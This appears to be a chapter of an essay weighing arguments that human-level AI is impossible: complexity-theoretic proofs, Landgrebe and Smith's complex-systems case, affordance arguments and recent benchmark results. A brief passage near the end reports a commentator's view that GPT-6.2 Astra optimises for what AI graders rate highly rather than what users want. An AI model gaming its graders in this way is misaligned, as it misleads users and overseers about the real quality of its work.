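NP-hardness is also a worst-case result. An algorithm counts as quick only if it is quick for every set of rules, so a few difficult sets can make a problem hard. The host's problem would be easy if each rule named only two people. "Invite Ann or Ben" means that if Ann is not invited, Ben must be, and the host could follow such consequences from person to person until she had a guest list or a contradiction.

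Training a neural network can be far easier in practice than in the worst case. In 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest published a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network of just three simple units can fit a set of examples perfectly, a result discussed in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026). Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of connections. They accept an imperfect fit, use far more units than the minimum needed, and work with data that nobody chose to be difficult.

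### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and has ideal conditions for doing so. She can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Her task, AI-by-Learning, is to find an algorithm no longer than a given length that meets this standard:

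chance of a human-like response ≥ chance of one by random guessing + ε

If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like in some situation, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time. Dr Ingenia's method only has to beat guessing by a margin ε, which can be as small as 1 divided by a fixed power of n, the size of the situation's description. If n is 1,000 and the power is 2, ε is one in a million, so a success rate of 5.0001% would be enough. The method is also allowed to fail on most of its attempts. The standard is low so that a proof that meeting it is intractable would also apply to every more ambitious attempt to copy people.

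The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, whose hardness Shuichi Hirahara established in 2022. A source produces strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a quick method for AI-by-Learning would solve this problem too:

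1. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the human response, so that guessing succeeds half the time.
2. Run the AI-by-Learning method on some examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on new examples.
4. If it does appreciably better than a coin toss, the labels must be predictable. If repeated attempts never produce such a program, they are not.

Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no quick solution, AI-by-Learning can't have one either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that creating human-like systems is "intrinsically computationally intractable" and that any built in the near future will be "at best decoys". A report of a talk by van Rooij, published on Neerlandistiek (2024), a website about Dutch language and literature, includes the important qualification that the result holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

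The theorem does not contradict the existence argument, since brains could be generally intelligent even if nobody could reconstruct one from a record of what people do.

### Is human behaviour the hard case?

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the proof goes wrong in step 1. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method that learned human behaviour well might therefore fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, and that failure would not count against it. For example, a computer could produce the labels by scrambling the strings cryptographically, so that no practical learner could predict them, but nobody has shown that human responses are that hard to predict.

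Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no machine can learn to classify these photographs, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

If D can be anything, the theorem shows only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s. The no-free-lunch theorems are weak evidence about real tasks for a similar reason. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow those of grammar. A learner with suitable inductive biases could exploit that structure even if it failed on other data.

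Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound, because Dr Ingenia works under better conditions than any real engineer. Guerzhoy replies that they also made her task harder by requiring a method that works for every distribution.

He considers repairing the proof by arguing that some human behaviour may be unlearnable because people can carry out algorithms, including cryptographic ones. But people usually need pen and paper for such work, and examples that included the written steps might be much easier to learn from. If the examples left out a secret key, no learner, including another person, could predict the encrypted messages, so a machine could fail at this and still be human-like.

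Guerzhoy reads van Rooij as stressing that the theorem covers only distributions a computer can sample quickly. He replies that these still include data no human would produce. In a 2026 article described in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij and Guest repeat the original conclusion. Van Rooij says there that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". The article emphasises that people cope with an unlimited range of situations and that training costs rise steeply as the range widens, but it does not answer Guerzhoy's objection. A wide range of situations can still share a lot of structure, as Goldblum and colleagues found with datasets from unrelated fields.

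Guerzhoy's objection shows that the theorem does not prove that human behaviour is too hard to learn computationally. He accepts that he has not shown human behaviour to be learnable, and that researchers may never find the right inductive biases. Children are some evidence that suitable biases exist, because they learn to speak and act like the people around them from a limited number of examples. The theorem does not show how hard it would be to give a machine similar biases.

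### Why Bayesian inference is hard

Complexity theory also creates difficulties for theories of the brain. According to many of these theories, the brain performs Bayesian inference, which Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 to be NP-hard in general. To see why, suppose the host tosses a coin for each of the 100 people to decide whether to invite them. The probability that the resulting list satisfies every rule is the number of lists that work divided by 2¹⁰⁰. Anyone who could calculate this probability would know whether any list works, because the probability is zero only if none does.

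Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the answer is also NP-hard in general. Suppose a bell always rings if the host's random list satisfies every rule, and rings with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ if the list breaks a rule. If the bell rings, how likely is it that the list satisfies every rule?

- If no list works, the ring was an accident and the probability is 0.
- If at least one list works, the host had a chance of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of picking it. That is at least 2¹⁰⁰ times the chance of an accident, so the probability is almost 1.

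An estimate that could be wrong by as much as 0.4 would still distinguish these cases and solve the host's original problem.

Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij used results of this kind in 2011 to criticise Bayesian theories of the mind. Supporters of these theories often concede that exact inference requires too much computation and say the brain approximates it. Kwisthout and colleagues replied that approximating doesn't remove the difficulty unless the theory also explains what makes the brain's problems easier than the general case.

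One possible explanation is that the causes in the world are not too entangled. If 100 yes-or-no causes form a chain, in which each depends directly only on the one before, a computer can find the probability of the last by working along the chain. Each link takes four multiplications, so the whole chain takes about 400, even though the causes have about 10³⁰ possible combinations. The brain must either rely on structure like this or settle for less accurate answers than Bayes' rule would give, and it could well do both.

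Van Rooij responds to hardness in this case by looking for a restriction that makes the problem manageable, and Guerzhoy asks for the same treatment of machine learning. People plainly do perceive and reason, so if they do it by Bayesian inference, such a restriction must exist, but whether machines can learn to think as people do is the question in dispute.

### Thinking only as much as it is worth

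An ideal agent such as AIXI chooses the best action no matter how much computation is needed to find it. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard that a real machine could meet. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. The standard applies to the whole program, not to each decision, so a bounded-optimal program can use a rule of thumb that sometimes leads to mistakes.

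Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply this idea to people and call it resource rationality. They propose that people's mental strategies make good use of limited time and computing power. Suppose someone must choose between two answers, one with a 70% chance of being right, but can judge how likely each is to be right only by imagining cases. Each imagined case has a 70% chance of favouring the more likely answer, and the person picks the answer that most of the cases favour.

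One case leads to the right answer 58% of the time, three cases 61%, and an unlimited number 70%. If a right answer is worth 1 and each case takes time worth 0.02, the net value is 0.58 − 0.02 = 0.56 for one case and 0.61 − 0.06 = 0.55 for three. Stopping after one case is therefore the better strategy, though it may look careless.

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun gave a general formula for this kind of trade-off in 2013:

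net value = Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here U(x) is the utility of option x, p₀ gives the agent's choice probabilities before it thinks, and p gives them after. KL, the same measure as in variational free energy, is the amount of information the agent uses in moving from p₀ to p, and each nat of it lowers the net value by 1/β. The net value is highest when p(x) is proportional to p₀(x) × e^(βU(x)).

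Suppose one option is worth 1 and the other 0, and an agent that didn't think would choose each half the time.

| Price of one nat (1/β) | Chance of choosing the better option | Information used, in nats | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 0.005 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 99% | 0.65 | 0.86 |

An agent that always chose the better option would use 0.69 nats. With a penalty of 1 per nat, its net value would be 0.31, which is worse than the 0.5 it would get by tossing a coin.

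The formula penalizes the use of information but not the number of computing steps. The host's question has a yes-or-no answer, so learning the answer takes at most 0.69 nats of information, but computing it could take an enormous number of steps. Bowers and Davis's complaint about Bayesian models also applies here if the modeller is free to choose the penalties. Finding the best trade-off can also be intractable, although people need not solve that problem for each decision if evolution and experience have already given them good strategies.

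Engineers can make the same compromises the brain makes. If the brain gets by without exact solutions to NP-hard problems, a machine could match it without them too.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

We can infer little about how many steps a problem requires from the fact that it is NP-hard. An algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps is slower than polynomial, but for n = 100 it needs about 2 × 10¹³ steps, which a computer doing a billion steps per second would finish in under six hours. At the same speed, 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take the 40 trillion years in the host's example.

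Theorists often argue for running times of the second kind by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables (people, in the host's problem).

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had disproved the hypothesis, and its rival Anthropic released a disproof hours later. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so on large enough problems it would be faster than 2^(cn) for any c. Both companies' algorithms also count the solutions. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports the companies' claim that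 their models found nearly identical proofs on the same day, 16 October.

Both companies checked their proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. This is strong evidence, but specialists still need to confirm that the formal version states the right theorem. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are helping to organise an independent review. All three warned that their involvement should not count as certification, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports. Williams had long doubted the hypothesis and felt "vindicated", according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

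Other experts have published simpler versions of the proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by two complexity theorists, calls the hypothesis "toast", although its author had not verified the proof. Genewein and colleagues use the more cautious phrase "candidate refutations". The review had not reached a verdict by 7 November, according to *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026). The hypothesis is probably false, but independent experts have not yet confirmed this.

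Even a correct disproof would not make the host's problem easy. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is proportional to n × log log n ÷ √(log n). If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent at 65,536 variables is exactly n, the same as for trying every combination. The exponent falls to half of n only at about 10⁷⁷ variables. This algorithm shows only what is possible in principle, though later ones may do much better.

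The disproof would leave P versus NP open, so it would not affect the proofs that Perfect-vs-Chance and Bayesian inference are NP-hard. It would affect claims about exactly how hard such problems are. For example, theorists had shown that if ETH is true, it takes exponential time to solve Clique, the problem of finding a large group of people who all know each other. That result would still hold, but it would no longer be a reason to think Clique takes that long. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assume ETH. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist, said that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

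The new algorithms would also calculate the probability in the host's coin-tossing example, since that only requires counting the lists that work. They would take fewer than exponentially many steps, so at least some Bayesian inference would be faster in the worst case than theorists had assumed.

NP-hardness alone does not support van Rooij and Guest's claim that even astronomical resources could not bring AI close to human cognition. They would also need an assumption about how quickly the computation required for learning grows, and this could not be the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) if its disproof holds. They would then have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

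## Are living minds too complex for any program to model?

Van Rooij and Guest argue that the search for a human-like program would take too long. Jobst Landgrebe, who has run an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think the search is hopeless for a different reason: mathematics cannot supply the model that such a program would need. They made this case at length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Walid Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. In outline it goes:

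1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features they attribute to complex systems. Such a system gains and loses parts, and different kinds of part interact in different ways. Several physical forces act on it at once. A supply of energy keeps it from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and tiny differences in its starting state can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic,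 the feature that matters most in the latest version of the argument.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can partly model complex systems such as minds. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best possible emulation of a mind to a weather forecast, which captures some of the weather for some purposes. Their earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), applied the same reasoning only to conversation. It claimed that no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible and that AGI, which would have to converse, is therefore impossible.

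### A gamble that makes the average player rich

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. For example, one die rolled a thousand times and a thousand dice each rolled once both average about 3.5.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player flips a fair coin, and their wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 depending on the result.

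- average growth factor across all players: ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05
- growth factor per round for a typical player: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

So average wealth grows by 5% a round while the typical player loses about 5%. Suppose four players start with £100 each and play two rounds, and each gets a different one of the four possible results. They finish with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about £13,000, but a player who has won exactly half the rounds has 52 pence. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

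In machine learning, the usual guarantee that a trained network will do well on new examples assumes that they come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the data a system receives in use will always differ in distribution from its training data, and good results in training don't guarantee good results in use.

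The gamble shows that this doesn't follow from non-ergodicity alone. Its rule never changes and fits in one sentence. A learner that had recorded the two multipliers could work out both the growth of the average and the decline of the typical player's wealth. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the example is simple and say that it does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on the missing patterns rather than on non-ergodicity. They would have to show that the situations people deal with contain too few lasting patterns to learn from, and the success of ordinary habits, grammar and much of science suggests otherwise.

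The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove that a program will fail. By the no-free-lunch theorems, human learners have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. Yet a brain has only its own past and its species' past to draw on. Either that past can be enough to deal with a new situation, or the brain has some further resource, which they don't identify beyond saying that the brain is a complex system.

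Landgrebe and Smith's case is stronger against people who rely on the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as anyone likes. As Landgrebe and Smith point out, the theorem assumes a fixed function and does not guarantee that training will find the right settings. It is therefore very little evidence of what networks can learn.

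### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

Another reply is that if a brain is a physical system and computers can simulate physical systems, then a computer can simulate a brain. The second premise is David Deutsch's claim that a universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He defined its terms in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). A simulation is perfect if no experiment on its inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original. The computer must also work by "finite means", which means that each step takes at least some minimum time, involves only a finite part of the machine, and follows a rule that someone could write down in full.

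A Turing machine fails this test in classical physics. Classical objects can be in a continuous range of states, and there are infinitely more such states than possible inputs on a tape, so the machine can only approximate them. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that, as far as anyone knows, it can perfectly simulate every real finite system. Like any quantum computer, it can compute only those functions of whole numbers that a Turing machine can.

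Deutsch regards the principle as a claim about nature with the same standing as the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he concluded from the principle that AGI "must be possible", given enough time and memory.

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The first is that the principle is a conjecture, and that existing physics describes little of nature outside artificial or idealised settings. That is fair up to a point, but they are strict materialists and do not suggest that the brain breaks any physical law.

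Their second answer is that a simulation needs an equation and a starting state. For a brain, this would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings, and nobody could measure all that. They add that they do not claim a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its dynamics are known. This is a large concession, because their abstract calls AGI "mathematically impossible". The obstacle they describe here is a lack of knowledge, which would stop AGI only if its builders needed that knowledge.

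Lastly, they say that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But a living brain also follows only one trajectory, and it is intelligent even though it can't reliably predict its surroundings either.

Deutsch knew that his principle does not solve the problem of how to build an AGI. In the same essay, he wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming one than Turing would have been.

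### Copying one brain or making another

Whether the missing knowledge matters depends on what the builders are trying to make. Simon illustrates this with models of hurricanes. A model of one particular hurricane should predict when and where it will reach land, which may be impossible to do exactly. A model of hurricanes in general only has to produce a storm that develops as hurricanes do, and that storm need not match any real one.

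The difficulty of measuring 10²⁶ particles is an obstacle to copying a particular person, as mind uploading would require, but AGI requires only a new system of the right type. Simon adds that the right type is a system with human-level intelligence, which need not be as complex as a human being. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, similarly argues that human intelligence covers a range and a machine only has to get within it.

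Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim impossibility without proving it. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith instead show that known kinds of model fail, and cite eminent physicists who thought that no new mathematics would help. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus.

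Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand a perfect model. In their view, mathematics cannot model at any level of exactness how even a foraging parrot masters a situation it has never met. Even if that is true, it would rule out an intelligent machine only if the machine had to contain a model of something like the parrot. Step 2 of their argument makes this seem necessary because it uses "model" in two senses. Every program is a piece of mathematics, but it need not describe a brain. AlphaZero, for example, does not describe how a human Go player thinks.

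Perhaps the machine would instead need an adequate model of its surroundings. Simon poses a dilemma about what it means to "cope" with them. People deal with storms and stock markets using rough and often mistaken models, and computer models are their best tools for hurricanes. Either rough models are good enough for coping, in which case machines can use them too, or people do not cope either. Rapaport similarly argues that a self-driving car does not need to be provably safe to match human drivers, who often have accidents.

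Landgrebe and Smith could fall back on a weaker position, that a machine might need to *be* a complex system even if nobody needs a model of one. Simon sees no clear reason why a digital system couldn't be one. A neural network's settings change throughout training, and it can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never reach the rest, which makes the process non-ergodic. Landgrebe and Smith think digital examples mimic some of the outputs of complex systems without being complex. They may be right, but they would still need to say which missing feature affects behaviour, and how.

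### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue from a more specific ability. An affordance is an opportunity or an obstacle that the surroundings present to a creature with particular goals and abilities. A coat keeps its owner warm, but a stranded sailor could also wave it as a flag, and a cook could smother a fire with it. Their reasoning is roughly this:

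1. A general intelligence must be able to improvise, which means finding and exploiting new affordances.
2. The uses of an object depend on who has it, what they want and what else is around, so nobody can list them all in advance.
3. An algorithm cannot deal with what nobody can define in advance.
4. So no machine equivalent to a Turing machine can fully achieve AGI, even if it controls a robot.

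Roli and colleagues illustrate the point with a riddle that looks like a set of sums but has no simple algebraic answer. The solution is to count the closed loops in the digits. An 8 has two, a 6 has one and a 7 has none. Solving the riddle requires seeing the digits as drawings instead of quantities, and Roli and colleagues hold that such insights are not algorithmic.

Step 3 is the weak step. A short program can test whether any given number is prime, even though nobody can list all the primes. Possible uses are much vaguer than numbers, so Roli and colleagues might answer that a program would have no fixed stock of candidates to test. But a robot only needs a stock of movements. Waving a coat is a series of muscle commands in a person and of motor commands in a robot, and either could find out what the series achieves by trying it or by predicting the result. There are far too many combinations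 to go through one by one, so the robot would need a good way to narrow them down. This makes the task depend on computing time and inductive bias, but it doesn't make it uncomputable.

*World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023), a survey of robotics research, agrees that the same surroundings offer different possibilities for action, or affordances, to different bodies. It concludes that each agent must learn its affordances for itself. It treats what the agent learns as a world model, which predicts how things will change if the agent acts. Someone can therefore accept the first two steps of the argument and treat them as a specification for a learning machine, although the survey doesn't show that robots can improvise as people do.

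Roli and colleagues also separate organisms from machines for a deeper reason. An organism continually makes and repairs the parts that keep it alive, so it has needs, and those needs give it goals. A textbook AI "agent" converts sensor readings into actions. Roli and colleagues count choosing and adjusting one's own goals as part of general intelligence. By that definition, a machine that only pursued other people's goals would fall short, though it could still qualify if general intelligence required only a broad range of abilities. They accept that computers might achieve "quite impressive and general abilities", so the disagreement is partly about what counts as AGI.

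### Knowing what matters

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to everything an organism pays attention to. Someone in a room filling with smoke, for example, notices the door and ignores the pattern on the curtains. No finite set of rules seems able to state in advance what will matter in every situation. Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem, and Dreyfus raised it as an objection to AI in the 1960s. According to the editorial *Varieties of agency*, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms have to work out what is relevant, whereas an algorithm has no such problem of its own and therefore no real agency or cognition.

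Caring about an outcome is different from picking out what bears on it. A program that finds the one dangerous result in a thousand blood tests has picked out what is relevant to the patient, although it has nothing at stake. Jaeger and colleagues may be right that only living things care, but their argument would limit general intelligence only if a system that cared about nothing must be worse at picking out what is relevant across a wide range of situations. That may be true, but it is a prediction about performance that experiments on machines can test.

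Critics have also questioned the claim that machines lack the right inner organisation. Simon notes that neural networks have attention mechanisms so that they can handle context. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model's trained weights and input text already give it an internal history. They do, but this answers only half of the argument, because having a history doesn't give a model needs. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, reject the idea that only organisms can be agents, although they doubt that ordinary chips will ever produce a superintelligence.

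### Does thinking need living matter?

Many defenders of AI assume substrate independence, the idea that thinking depends on the pattern of processing and not on the material that carries it out. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2022 that energy undermines this idea, because real information processing uses energy and the amount depends on the material. An animal would not survive if its brain thought the right thoughts too slowly or needed more food than the animal could find. This is a good objection to treating the material as irrelevant, but it doesn't rule out another material doing the same job, though that material may need more energy.

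Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" in the same year. Ordinary software is immortal because any suitable computer can run an exact copy. This requires chips that all behave identically, which takes energy. Hinton suggested letting each device learn to use the quirks of its own components instead. The device could run on far less power, but whatever it had learned would be useless on any other device and would be lost when it broke. Hinton accepts mortality for the sake of efficiency and does not consider it necessary for intelligence. He has since emphasised that digital systems have an advantage because they can share what they learn by copying it.

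Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston took up the idea in 2023 and tied it to the free-energy principle. They proposed machines whose computing, like an organism's, would be inseparable from what they do to stay in existence. Their proposal resembles Roli and colleagues' account of organisms, but it is a plan for building machines. If it worked, living things would no longer be the only things organised in this way.

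Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru hold a view they call biological computationalism, that brains compute, but not as digital machines do. In the brain, discrete events such as the firing of a neuron mix with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. Processes at every scale affect one another, so the program can't be cleanly separated from the tissue. The brain's limited energy supply shapes all of this. Milinkovic and Aru use these differences to explain why digital AI might lack consciousness, not to argue that there is some task it could never do.

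People in this debate often confuse intelligence with consciousness. Landgrebe and Smith also claim that machines will never have a will or consciousness, on the grounds that nobody can model these mathematically either. Even if they are right, a machine without them could still solve every problem a person can. To show that a lack of consciousness limits intelligence, someone would have to identify a task that requires experience and explain why no unconscious process could do it.

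### What brain simulations have achieved

The most detailed simulations of brain tissue are very slow. Stiefel and Coggan describe one by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which set out to reconstruct a mouse brain from biological data. Simulating one second of activity in a cortical circuit of 10 million neurons took more than eight hours, about 30,000 times slower than real time. In 2025, another team used Japan's Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons.

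The Blue Brain simulation produced electrical activity, not the behaviour of a mouse. Although detailed, it also left out a great deal. The omissions Stiefel and Coggan list include changes in the strength of synapses, which learning depends on, as well as chemicals that alter how whole circuits respond, direct electrical connections between neurons, and many of the molecular networks inside each cell. They believe that any machine, however it was built, would need a similar amount of computation to match a brain, and that highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice". If they are right, this is a serious practical obstacle. But they base this view on the complexity of the tissue, and nobody knows how much of that complexity contributes to intelligence.

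Work on the fruit fly suggests that a drastically simplified model of a brain can still predict some behaviour. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled almost the whole adult fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, from a map of its connections (a connectome). Every model neuron followed the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing when they passed a threshold. The model had no body, hormones or ability to learn. When the researchers stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which neurons in between were needed for this response, and experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested.

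The map came from one fly and the tests used others, so the researchers captured something about flies in general without reproducing the state of any individual. Simon says AGI would need this kind of modelling. However, extending the mouthparts towards sugar is close to a reflex, and because the model cannot learn, it can't be used to test whether the same shortcuts would work for the parrot's improvisation.

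## What do present AI systems show about these arguments?

AI systems that learn from data are better evidence about general intelligence than a simulated fly brain that cannot learn. None of the impossibility arguments yields exact predictions about these systems, but each suggests roughly where they should succeed or fail.

| Argument | What one would expect of learned systems |
|---|---|
| The no-free-lunch theorems | Success only on tasks that suit the system's inductive bias |
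| Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem | A lasting weakness in mathematics that needs understanding, not just calculation |
| Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues on intractable learning | Imitation of people that breaks down as situations become more varied |
| Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems | Good results on data like the training data, and failure on anything new |
| Roli and colleagues on affordances | Inability to improvise or to set goals |

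Some of these expectations go beyond the arguments themselves. Gödel's theorem, for instance, doesn't stop a machine from being excellent at mathematics.

### Games without instructions

François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to build tests based on that idea. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 small video games, 110 of them private. Players see a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but they are not told the rules or the goal. The games contain no words or numbers, so players must rely on basic ideas such as objects and gravity.

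Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. On that basis, it claims that humans can solve 100% of the games, which does not mean that a typical person could solve them all.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with a representative person:

level score = (person's actions ÷ AI's actions)²

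If the person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level contributes only a fifteenth of the score. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. A system could get that score by matching people on the first level of one game in thirteen and failing every other level.

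Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 55 of the private games with the foundation's Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers, and this one lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensing long histories.

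Many people compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. Memory matters a great deal. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that similar features tripled Sol's result.

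Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That would be a serious objection to the higher score if the harness contained hints about the games, but OpenAI's features are for general use. By contrast, a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, although it compares this to calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. Even without the extra features, the score of 62.7% is far higher than one would expect from a system that could deal only with familiar material.

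### Contamination, flawed tests and Goodhart's law

Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. In July 2025, the institute Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems on which the best AI score was then about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%). The 2025 and 2026 scores are not strictly comparable because of the corrections, but the corrections could hardly explain most of the rise.

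Landgrebe and Smith argue that such scores are poor evidence of general ability. One reason is contamination. When test questions or answers get into the training data, a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. In one study they cite, researchers hid incorrect options from multiple-choice questions, and commercial models could guess what the missing options were. It's hard to see how the models could do this unless the questions were in their training data.

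Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems on which leading systems scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that uses code unavailable to the public, leading models scored about 23% when it was released.

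Contamination in SWE-bench Verified makes models look more capable than they are, while tests that reject correct solutions make them look less capable. The audit is a good reason to distrust the benchmark, but it does not show how capable the models were.

Landgrebe and Smith see a more general problem in Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, may be an example. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that it solves extremely hard problems but often fails to grasp what its user wants, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's judgement, but it fits what one would expect, given Goodhart's law, from training against automatic graders.

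### Private tests and unsolved problems

Keeping test questions secret makes it less likely that models have trained on them. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, rebuilt its index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers. The best models from Anthropic and OpenAI still led, with scores of 58 and 57. The leader's margin over the best open-weight model, whose trained settings anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12. The margin may have grown because some developers had tuned their models to public tests, or because the new index contains different tasks.

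Keeping test questions secret does not fully solve the problem, because a model can train on millions of similar questions. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests, either by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 described the number 3 as green, which matches the colour code in those tests, although nobody had mentioned the code or the tests to the model. The foundation therefore made the private games in *ARC-AGI-3* different from the public ones.

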